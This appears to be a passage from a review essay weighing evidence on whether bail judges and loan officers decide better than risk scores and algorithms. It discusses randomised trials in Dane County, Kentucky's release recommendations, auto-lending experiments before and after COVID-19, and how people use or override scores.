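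For the same reason, the New York result doesn't apply to every tool a court might buy. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA's recommendations alone produced more errors about new crime, and more false positives, than the judges did. Whether a model predicts better than judges depends on the model, and the best evidence that one does comes from a model that the researchers in the New York study built from the city's data.

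### Whether the judges wanted something else

A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have predicted the risk correctly and accepted it, because he has a job to lose or because the worst he is likely to do is miss a hearing. If she cares much more about preventing violence than missed court dates, a model that outperforms her on missed court dates has outperformed her on something that wasn't her main goal. This omitted payoff problem can undermine any study that infers a judge's predictions from her decisions.

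Judges may have aims beyond the outcome a model predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law gives judges a narrower purpose there than in sentencing, and they also checked their results against other aims judges might have. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. The gains remained when the researchers allowed for the possibility that judges were more lenient toward defendants with jobs or families.

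These checks work well for aims that the researchers thought of and had data on. But a judge might also have wanted to reassure a frightened victim, or to spare a defendant whose mother depended on him, and researchers could not see this in any dataset. Critics could argue, perhaps rightly, that the law doesn't allow her to pursue such aims. In that case, her fault would be disobeying the law rather than predicting badly.

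Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to avoid the difficulty by assuming less about what judges want. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied his method to the New York data and explained its logic. The method tests whether a judge's actual decisions are consistent with three assumptions: she has her own view of how bad each kind of error is, she can see things about the case that the data leave out, and she predicts accurately from everything she sees.

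A judge's decisions can sometimes show that she predicts risk inaccurately or holds defendants to different standards. A judge who predicts accurately and weighs all defendants by the same standard has, in effect, a cut-off. She releases people whose risk is below it and jails people whose risk is above it, so no group she releases can be riskier on average than a group she jails. But suppose that 45% of the people a judge releases with several past missed court dates miss court again. Suppose she also jails many people with no missed dates, and the results of more lenient judges show that at most 30% of them would have missed court. No cut-off, high or low, could produce this pattern. Information missing from the data can't explain it either, because the argument already assumes that she used whatever she knew.

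The judge might still treat people who have missed court dates more gently for some reason unrelated to risk. The test therefore has to assume that certain facts matter to her only as evidence of what the defendant will do. This is a weaker assumption than that she cares only about missed court dates, but a reader who rejects it can reject the result.

Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York's judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The true share could be higher, because the test detects only patterns that no consistent aim could explain. A judge who passes it might still predict worse than a good model.

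He then simulated replacing the judges' decisions with those of an algorithm that averaged two standard kinds of model. Replacing decisions only where judges made systematic mistakes produced better results than judges alone. Whether replacing every decision also improved results depended on how much weight a policymaker put on each kind of error. Kleinberg and colleagues used the same data and reported large gains from replacing every decision, but they assumed more about what makes a decision good. Under weaker assumptions, the data give stronger support for dividing cases between judges and the algorithm than for full automation.

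In an interview with Blanding for an MIT website, Rambachan said that the algorithm should decide cases where the defendant has characteristics that tend to lead judges to make mistakes, and that judges should decide the rest. Kentucky instead divides cases by charge and risk. A court that wanted to adopt Rambachan's approach would first have to study which defendants its own judges misjudge, and it could do that properly only if it assigned cases to judges nearly at random. Rambachan thinks that lenders could divide loan applications in the same way.

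### Loan officers against an algorithm

Lenders can run a cleaner experiment than courts because they can randomly assign applications to a person or a machine. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, report an experiment in car lending that randomly assigned each application to an algorithm or to a human underwriter, the employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit, and their default rate was 6.8% lower in relative terms. If 10% of the human underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the algorithm's would have.

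On simple, low-risk loans, the algorithm and the human underwriters did about equally well. As loans became riskier or more complicated, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly steady.

The experiment suggests that people do worst on the hard cases, which is a problem for a common way of dividing the work. The German banks in HIIG's study let software decide the clear applications and send the unclear ones to an analyst, and American car lenders do much the same. Dividing cases can still be defended, but the defense needs a better account of which cases suit a person. A loan with many interacting terms is hard because there is a lot of recorded information to combine, which computers do well. People are better suited to applications that are hard because the record leaves something out, such as an innocent explanation for a bad year. Sending both kinds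 to an analyst because they are "unclear" gives the analyst some work that suits software better.

Prediction explains only part of the gap. The algorithm's lead was larger at points in the process where an employee's interests were more likely to differ from the employer's, which economists call an agency conflict. For example, an underwriter whose bonus depended on the number of loans approved might approve one she expected to go bad, and the lender would lose money even though her forecast was right. A judge deciding bail may have good aims besides accurate prediction, so a study that ignores them may be unfair to her. But an underwriter's other aims may serve only herself, and the lender has good reason to want them removed.

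Both figures also describe loans from the lender's side, and a higher profit is compatible with more false positives or with fewer.

Miao Liu's *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2022) examines small-business loans at a lender whose files contained all the recorded information that the loan officers had. Liu could therefore split each decision into a part explained by the record and a part that came from soft information. A machine-learning model used the record much better than the officers did. The officers used only a few of the facts that were useful in the model, and they paid most attention to striking ones, such as a large jump in cash flow.

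So far the loan officers resemble the New York judges, who gave too much weight to the current charge. But the loan officers treated the striking facts as red flags and asked more questions about them, which gave them soft information the model didn't have. The difference may be partly due to time. A loan officer who notices a strange cash flow can call the owner, whereas a bail judge with a few minutes per case has little chance to follow up on anything.

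### When the economy changed

A model is trained on past data, so it should do worst when conditions suddenly change. *When Models Fail* (Khoei 2025), a job market paper, tests this on American car loans before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

The paper also describes how lenders in this market divide decisions between software and credit analysts. The software passes an application to an analyst if it falls outside the limits for automatic approval or contains inconsistent data, such as a social security number that doesn't match the address. Analysts judge these applications without seeing all the factors behind the software's recommendation. Capital One, Ford Credit and several others rely almost entirely on automated decisions, while Nissan's finance company has people decide more than half of its loans. Fifth Third Bank was the only lender in the data that used human underwriters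 for everything. The share of automated loans hardly changed between 2018 and 2022.

Khoei had no experiment, so she looked for similar borrowers who were treated differently. At Nissan, the chance of an automated decision jumps by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. At Volkswagen's finance company, it jumps by 20 points at a score of 660 and by 24 at 700. A borrower with a score of 719 is much like one with 721, so a difference in their defaults may reflect whether the decision was automated. Khoei compared 179,968 loans near these cut-offs, from before and after the pandemic began.

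Before the pandemic she found no significant difference between automated and human decisions. This fits the experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, because the cut-offs lie at fairly high credit scores, where their two groups also performed alike. After it began, automated loans did worse. She then compared fully automated lenders with lenders that used both methods, and found a smaller change in the same direction:

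| Default within | Rise for automated loans near the cut-offs | Average default rate in that sample | Rise at fully automated lenders | Average default rate across all lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | 0.3% | 1.2 points | 1.2% |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.4% | 1.9 points | 2.9% |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.7% | 2.6 points | 4.7% |

The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. The estimated rise of 14.3 points near the cut-offs is hard to believe in a group of loans of which only 2.7% defaulted. The method may be partly responsible. After Khoei allows for other differences between the loans, crossing a cut-off changes who decides in only about 8 cases out of 100. The calculation in effect divides a small difference in defaults by about 0.085, which magnifies any error in that difference nearly twelve times. The comparison between lenders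 gives more believable numbers, but fully automated lenders may differ from the others in ways that mattered during the pandemic.

Khoei's explanation is that the analysts noticed that good credit scores meant less than before, because government payments and pauses on debt collection had pushed scores up, and that some industries were about to lay people off. The software did not adjust for these changes. Compared with automated loans, the loans that analysts approved became smaller and shorter, and covered less of the car's price. The data show this change in loan terms but not what the analysts were thinking, so that part of the explanation is an inference. Automated loans also had higher interest rates after the pandemic began, and higher monthly payments make borrowers more likely to fall behind. Some of the extra defaults may therefore come from the price of the loans and not from bad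 predictions.

Other research supports the same conclusion. Khoei cites a study by Bao and Huang of loans in China that were outstanding when the pandemic began. Over the next six months, late payments rose sharply on loans from financial technology firms but stayed level on bank loans.

The extra defaults at fully automated lenders were concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the price of the car. In the experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, the algorithm had its biggest lead over humans on loans to risky borrowers. These findings are compatible because prediction matters most for risky loans, so the better predictor, whether human or algorithm, will have its largest advantage there. Which one predicts better can depend on whether the recent past is still a good guide.

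The algorithms' disadvantage shrank over the three years after the pandemic began, probably because lenders updated their models as new repayment data came in. A lender can't retrain a model on the defaults of a crisis until borrowers have had time to default, so it helps to have analysts who can make decisions in the meantime. Lenders that used both methods shifted some work to people, but the automated share of their loans fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which Khoei attributes to a shortage of trained staff. Fully automated lenders had nobody to shift the work to. Lenders therefore have a reason to keep some underwriters even if an algorithm does better in normal years, although crises may be too rare to justify the cost.

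### Why laboratory contests disagree

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by having people and a model make predictions about the same past cases with known outcomes. In a 2018 study of this kind, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave short descriptions of defendants to people recruited online, who predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts. Many readers took this as strong evidence against such tools. *Psychological AI*, an article on building algorithms from what psychologists know about human judgment, points out that COMPAS uses more than 130 undisclosed variables yet predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

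Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got almost the same result. But in three other datasets, the algorithms predicted more accurately than people did. The gap was especially wide when participants weren't told after each answer whether they had been right, feedback that participants in the original experiment had received. The algorithms were also more accurate when both they and the participants were given a longer list of risk factors.

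The feedback probably explains much of the disagreement. Someone who hears the right answer after every case soon learns roughly how many of these defendants reoffend, and can adjust. But judges may wait months to learn how a released defendant behaved, if they hear at all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore think Dressel and Farid's participants probably did well because of the study's design.

The result with more risk factors shows a different kind of advantage for the algorithms, which made better use of the extra information than the participants did. Liu's loan officers also had difficulty using the information in their files.

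Even the later experiments may overstate how well people predict, because participants saw a tidy list of relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find those facts among police reports, victims' statements and arguments from both sides. The experiments also put people at a disadvantage, because participants couldn't see the defendant or ask questions, which might help a human decision-maker. The participants were also members of the public, not judges. The experiments are good evidence of how well people combine recorded facts, but studies of real decisions, like those from New York, are needed to show whether a judge's other information makes up for being worse at combining those facts.

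*Psychological AI* also concludes that a good rule can be very simple. It describes a method called select-regress-and-round for predicting missed court dates. A computer selects a few useful facts and estimates a weight for each. It then rounds the weights, as the PSA's developers seem to have done, giving up some precision to improve the predictions. If a rule this simple can predict as well as a complicated one, a court can have the consistency of a model and still let defendants check the arithmetic behind their scores.

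### Language models

Almost all of this evidence concerns models trained for one task on tables of past cases. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can read text such as a police report or a letter from an employer, so it could in principle use some of the information that a risk score leaves out.

There is much less evidence on how well such models would decide bail or credit cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested one, Meta's Llama 3, in their Dane County study and found that replacing the judge with it would have led to worse decisions about cash bail. Llama 3 came out in 2024, and far more capable models have appeared since, so the result is weak evidence about models from 2025 and 2026. The study's method can assess decision rules that were not part of the original trial, so researchers could test a newer model the same way without waiting for another court to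 run an experiment.

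## How judges and loan officers respond when they are given a score

A court that adopts a risk score often changes other things at the same time, such as its bail rules, so comparing its decisions before and after can be a misleading way to measure the score's effect. A court in Wisconsin avoided this problem by choosing at random which cases the judge would see with a score.

### A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

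Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the trial, which to their knowledge was the first to test how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' real decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a clerk in Dane County numbered new cases in order of arrival, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge received a printout only if the case number was even. It gave the scores, the age and criminal record they were based on, and a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up, so prosecutors couldn't time a charge to get or avoid a printout.

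In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the record. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

The results so far cover 1,891 people, with only the first hearing counted for anyone who had several. Imai and colleagues give these totals:

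| Decision | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 | 705 |
| Smaller cash bail (about $1,000 or less) | 132 | 130 |
| Larger cash bail | 106 | 113 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group, with and without the printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared each decision with the recommendation in that case. The judge departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually by being more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, which chance would not easily explain. Because agreement rose while the number of signature bonds stayed the same, the printout probably moved some people from a signature bond to cash bail and a similar number the other way.

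Imai and colleagues found some evidence that seeing the PSA changed the judge's decisions differently for women and men. Without the PSA, the judge set cash bail for 41 of 196 women (21%) and 197 of 747 men (26%). With it, the judge set cash bail for 33 of 204 women (16%) and 210 of 744 men (28%). The judge seemed to become more lenient towards women at every level of risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. If the pattern is real, it comes from how the judge used the scores, because the PSA doesn't use gender. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, and they found little effect on racial differences.

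### How chance reveals a difference in errors

A judge who becomes stricter with some people and more lenient with others may be making better decisions, worse ones, or neither. To find out, the researchers had to compare errors, including the false positives that nobody can see. The counts from Imai and colleagues show how this works when the error concerns new crime:

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
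|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

The top row contains the false negatives, which fell by about 1.1 points when the judge had the PSA. The false positives are somewhere in the bottom row, mixed with people who would have committed a new crime on a signature bond. The researchers can still work out how much the false positives changed:

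1. Chance divided the cases, so the share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from luck.
2. Each of these people got either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was a false positive. The correct signature bonds and the false positives therefore add up to the same total in both groups.
3. Correct signature bonds were about 0.7 points more common with the PSA, so false positives must have been about 0.7 points less common.

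False positives were 0.7 percentage points lower with the PSA, whatever share of people would have stayed out of trouble. If that share was 60%, false positives were 7.6% of cases without the PSA and 6.9% with it. If it was 70%, they were 17.6% and 16.9%.

Together, the two changes amount to a fall in total errors of a little under 2 points. This could be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the same counts gives a margin of error of about 7 points in each direction. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for differences between the cases. They found no significant effect on false negatives, false positives or total errors, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white arrestees. The trial therefore gives no good reason to think the PSA improved the judge's decisions, but it doesn't rule out a moderate improvement or moderate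 harm.

The method also relies on two assumptions that random assignment doesn't guarantee. The printout must affect defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if a judge told a defendant about a high score and the defendant then behaved differently. The judge must also decide the odd-numbered cases as if the even-numbered ones had never come with scores. A judge who had read hundreds of printouts might learn which facts the PSA counts and give them more weight in every case, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller than it was. The researchers used only first arrests partly to make the second assumption more credible.

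### The PSA and a language model on their own

No defendant in Dane County had bail set by the PSA alone. But staff had calculated a recommendation for every defendant, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could ask what would have happened if the court had always followed the recommendations.

Where the judge and the PSA agreed, replacing the judge's decision with the PSA's recommendation changes nothing. Where the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the files record how the person behaved, which reveals whether cash bail would have been a mistake. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, nobody saw how the person would have behaved without cash bail, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results. There were relatively few such cases, because the PSA usually recommended the harsher option when the two disagreed, and so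 the gap between the best and worst results was small enough to be informative.

The PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, both overall and among men and non-white arrestees. The differences in false negatives were generally not significant. The PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher for non-white arrestees.

Whether the judge or the PSA did better overall depends on the loss ratio, which is the harm of a false positive (an unnecessary cash bail) divided by the harm of a false negative (a new crime). The judge did better at ratios of 1.78 and above. Below that, the result was inconclusive, so someone who considers the two errors equally bad (a ratio of 1) can't conclude from this trial that the judge did better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100. The comparison was also inconclusive among women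 and among white arrestees.

They also looked for cases in which seeing the recommendation would help the judge. Their best rule shows it only when the scores for missed court dates and new arrests are both fairly high and the violence flag is yes. Compared with never showing it, that rule would cut the error rate by only about 1 percentage point. A similar rule for when the judge should follow the PSA would cut it by even less.

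Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, with substantially more false positives in every group and no general difference in false negatives. The researchers gave it only the facts that go into the PSA and asked it to choose cash bail or release. They didn't include the police officer's account or the lawyers' arguments, so the comparison doesn't test whether a language model could make good use of the rest of the file.

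All of these results are interim. They cover about 40% of the trial's cases, from the first 12 months of randomisation, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method, not as the trial's final analysis. The planned two years of follow-up should have ended by about the end of 2021, but their project page, last updated in April 2026, lists no final report.

The data also come from a single county, and neither paper gives the number of judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that "the same human judge" decided cases with and without the PSA. If this means that one person decided every case, we can learn a good deal from the nearly 2,000 cases about how that judge used a score, but not about judges in general.

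### A recommendation without a new prediction

The Dane County judge received the scores and the recommendation together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Kentucky introduced scores and recommendations at different times. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used that difference in timing to study how a recommendation affects judges who already have the scores.

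In Kentucky at that time, a pretrial officer interviewed each defendant, added up points for risk and described the case to a judge by telephone. A score of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high (McKay). The judge heard the category but not the points. The law of June 2011, which recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, left the scoring formula unchanged. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

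The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the recommendation would have had to apply only to scores below 4 points, instead of to all scores below 14.

With the recommendation in place, the share of low- and moderate-risk cases released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. Albright found no similar rise among high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. Judges could already ask for the risk category, which suggests that the recommendation influenced them by more than the prediction it carried. Her data cover about 131,000 cases. She left out many minor offences because the same law told police to issue citations for them instead of making arrests.

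She then looked more closely at people on either side of the cut-off, whose risk was nearly the same:

1. After the law, people just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people just above.
2. Some of that gap had other causes. The judge heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and people just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points.
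3. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16% of people with 14 points avoided money bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which had been optional, so part of the change may come from judges hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright used the line between 5 and 6 points, where the category changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. Being on the low side raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges respond to the category the same way whenever they hear it, they were already using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, which is the 30–40% that Albright reports for cases near the cut-off.

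The 30–40% range allows for uncertainty about who had been using the category, but not for chance variation. The data from before the law cover less than three months, so the estimates for that period are noisy. Albright's 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* gave 50% for such cases. The paper was still under revision for a journal in December 2025, according to Albright's CV (2025).

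A simpler check supports the main finding. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could see without being told that these people were low risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose from 66% to about 81%.

The category can also affect a decision by itself. The difference between 5 and 6 points in the record changed the outcome for 8 to 10 people in every 100, because it changed the category the judge heard. The judges weren't being careless, since they couldn't know how close a case was to the line. A county could reduce this effect by giving judges the points as well as the category.

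### Who gets the blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes who gets the blame when a case goes wrong. In her model, the judge picks whichever choice is expected to do less damage to the judge's reputation. If the judge sets money bail, the expected damage is the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by the criticism for jailing someone. If the judge doesn't, it is the chance of a missed court date or new arrest multiplied by the criticism for letting the person go.

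In an invented case, a defendant has a 20% chance of getting into trouble if released without money bail, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets bail. Criticism for jailing someone does the judge 1 unit of harm, and criticism for a release that goes wrong does 4.

| | Expected cost of money bail | Expected cost of release without it | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | Money bail |
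| Release recommended, so criticism for a bad release falls to 2 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | Release |

The prediction is 20% in both rows, but the recommendation changes the decision because it lets the judge say the release followed state policy. Albright cites reports that judges in New York City often said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to.

Her results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, and judges may have followed it because they thought they ought to follow the law. They also had to give a reason to override it, so agreeing took slightly less effort. If judges were deferring to the legislature, recommendations written by a county might influence them much less.

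Fear of blame should also make judges reluctant to depart from a harsh recommendation, because a judge who releases a defendant against advice is easier to blame than one who had no advice. After a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime, people called for a Milwaukee prosecutor's removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the risk assessment.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the public benefited little from the judges following the recommendation more closely. The defendants and the model should not change with the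 date of an election, so the most likely explanation is the judges' concern for their own position.

Other evidence suggests that official advice can influence decisions regardless of the advice's quality. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, in which officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were too high or too low as a result still affected the sentences judges gave. She also cites David Hausman's finding that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement released half as many people after it removed recommendations to release from its risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, though, so this case can't isolate the effect of the recommendations as the Kentucky case can.

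### Judges who go their own way

In a less encouraging brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Kentucky's reform had little or no effect on how many people were in jail. They say the same of a Virginia reform that gave judges a risk assessment at sentencing. Both tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, but judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the advice.

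Albright's finding and Stevenson and Doleac's can both be right because the studies measured different things. Albright counted decisions not to set money bail, while Stevenson and Doleac looked at incarceration. A defendant who would have paid $500 and gone home is better off without money bail, but the jail holds the same number of people. Time may also matter. Stevenson's longer study of Kentucky, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that bail-setting changed markedly after the law, but the change wore off as judges returned to their earlier habits. A county that measured success in the first few months could get a misleading result.

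In Virginia, too, individual cases changed even though the total did not. Stevenson and Doleac's later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. Judges also made allowances for young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky because of their age. Many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy, so a judge can believe the prediction and still refuse to lengthen the sentence. In a study of compliance, that decision would count as disregarding the tool, though the judge may have understood it.

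Some judges hardly use the tool at all. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new risk assessment for sentencing. Some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss attributes this to three problems rather than to a general distrust of algorithms: years of opposition had led the state's sentencing commission to weaken the tool, information about it reached judges poorly, and counties had their own habits about what a judge should read. In a court with the same problems, even a much more accurate model could make no difference.

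In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan also found that judges' use of risk assessment varied widely. The judges they surveyed were divided over whether it belonged in sentencing. Garrett and Monahan think part of the remedy is to present the information better and give judges more structure for using it. They point out that criminal justice lacks the detailed regulations that other areas of law have for such assessments, including rules on peer review and on how courts should review their use.

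Judges may also hesitate to use a risk score because relying on an inaccurate one could damage their reputation. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) studies this concern among criminal court judges making pretrial decisions. People generally regard risk scores as objective, but a score can misrepresent a person's risk, and when it does, the official who relied on it may lose legitimacy too. Concern for reputation can therefore give a judge a reason to follow a score that the public trusts and to avoid relying on one that the public distrusts.

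Because of this variation, a tool's average effect is a poor guide to its effect on a particular defendant. If one judge follows every recommendation and another follows none, the average suggests moderate use, though neither judge uses the tool moderately. The variation also limits what can be concluded from the Dane County trial, which had very few judges and may have happened to include ones who make little use of scores.

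### Scores in front of a credit committee

A bank has more control over its employees than a court system has over judges. It can decide who sees a score, who may depart from it and what happens to an employee whose loans aren't repaid. In the German banks that HIIG studied, only the analysts who handle yellow cases have discretion like a judge's, since front-desk staff can't change a red result.

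In *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2013), Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar report a randomised experiment with a bank that lent to small businesses and relied heavily on soft information. Committees of bank employees decided on the loan applications. When they were given a score, the committees got more done and passed fewer decisions to managers above them, and the bank's lending became more profitable.

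The committees also worked harder and settled more applications when they expected a score to become available. They hadn't seen the score yet, so it couldn't have improved their predictions. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores gave committee members a stronger incentive to use information they already had. This is likely because the bank can compare the committee's judgment with the score, which makes careless work easier to spot.

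This resembles the explanation for Kentucky, because in both places the score or recommendation affected how other people would judge the decision-maker. In the bank, this pressure led people to study applications more carefully, whereas in the election study it led judges to follow advice to detain, with little change in misconduct. One difference is that a bank eventually sees whether its loans are repaid and wants to avoid both bad loans and missed business, while voters mostly see the releases that go wrong. A score can make people more careful if someone checks the results fairly, but if only one kind of mistake attracts criticism, the score may just help them avoid that criticism.

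The experiment involved one lender whose staff knew a lot about their borrowers. Its results may not apply to a large consumer lender, where an analyst sees little beyond the file and has less unused information to draw on.

### Too much trust or too little

The studies of judges provide more evidence that judges rely too little on recommendations than that they rely too much. In Dane County the judge departed from the recommendation in more than a quarter of cases, and in Kentucky, Virginia and Pennsylvania many judges decided cases much as they had before. Critics of advised decisions often worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny, and low average reliance doesn't rule it out in some cases. For example, a judge can ignore a recommendation to release and then follow one to detain during an election campaign.

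It is also hard to say how much people should trust a tool. A judge who follows it 70% of the time may be trusting it too much if it is wrong in half of the remaining cases, or too little if it is almost always right. The agreement rate isn't enough to tell which, because we also need evidence about whether the judge departs from the tool in the right cases. In Dane County, for example, more agreement would probably have meant more cash bail for people who didn't need it.

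In experiments reported in *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to estimate defendants' risk with help from a risk assessment. Participants did worse than the assessment alone, even though they could have matched it by copying its answer. They were also poor at judging its accuracy and their own. They responded to its advice differently according to race, tending to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

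A later experiment by Green and Chen (2021) suggests that a score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Some of the 2,140 participants decided whether to detain defendants before trial, and others decided whether the government should lend people money for home improvements. Participants who saw a risk assessment predicted risk more accurately, but the change in how they weighed it offset the potential benefit. In the bail cases they reacted more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases they became more cautious and approved 8.3% less aid.

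This is a different problem from trusting a score too much. A loan officer may correctly believe that an applicant has a 10% chance of default, and still refuse a loan she would otherwise have made because the screen shows that risk but not how much the family would benefit from a new roof. Making the score more accurate wouldn't help. Displaying information about the decision's other aims might, though Green and Chen's result doesn't show that it would.

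The participants in these experiments were not judges or loan officers, and no one went to jail because of their answers. Professionals have strong habits and experience with such cases, which may make a score less likely to sway them. Unlike the participants, they also have careers to protect, which may make them reluctant to go against a score. The experiments could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much scores influence professionals.

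Across many courts, risk assessment tools seem to have a small effect on detention. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues reviewed 22 studies in 2019 and found that adopting the tools was associated with small decreases in detention and other restrictive placements, especially for low-risk people. The decreases were no longer statistically significant once they removed the studies with a high risk of bias. The studies covered sentencing as well as bail, and often compared places or periods that differed in other ways, such as the money available for supervision.

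A county that wants fewer people to face cash bail therefore can't count on even an accurate score to achieve this. Kentucky's experience suggests that a clear recommendation to release, backed by the legislature, influences judges more than a risk category alone. But that influence doesn't depend on the prediction being good, so a legislature that set a harsh cut-off might push judges to be harsher just as effectively.

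## Whether people improve on the score when they overrule it

An override can add information to a decision or take it away. A loan officer who learns that an applicant is the plaintiff in a lawsuit, not the defendant, has information the score may not reflect. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant because another defendant's case shocked her that morning adds only noise. An average over many decisions mixes both kinds of override.

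In an invented example, a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Two judges each override 20 of them:

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Errors left in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| First judge | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Second judge | 4 | 16 | 32 |

The first judge makes far fewer errors than the tool, while the second does no better than if she had picked her 20 cases at random, since one in five of the tool's recommendations is wrong anyway. Averaging the two judges hides this difference, because their average of 22 errors is close to the tool's 20. If all errors count the same, a judge does more good than harm only when more than half of her overrides are right. With this tool, she has to find cases where it errs more than two and a half times as often as usual.

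Simply counting errors is a poor way to evaluate real bail decisions, though. Most defendants comply even when their scores are high, so a judge could lower the count by releasing more people, even without being able to tell risky defendants from safe ones.

### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their 2023 working paper describes the setting, a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first places in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk tool. They studied 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, decided by 62 judges. The city's own tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, often with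 regular check-ins. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

The judges generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing took less than five minutes by video link, usually without a prosecutor. Besides the scores and the facts behind them, the report contained facts that the tool didn't use, such as a description of the charge, the defendant's race and address, and sometimes a warning from a pretrial officer. In one case the defendant was homeless, and the officer had noted signs of mental illness and a threat to other people. The study therefore mainly tests overrides based on written reports, and provides little evidence about judges who question defendants at length.

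A judge may depart from a tool's recommendation because she wants to release more people in general, or because she disagrees with the tool about who is risky. Only the second reason involves prediction. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 84.5% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 84.5% with the lowest scores. If she disagreed with the tool only about how many people to release, both methods would release the same people and the same share would get into trouble, so any difference in that share must come from whom she chose.

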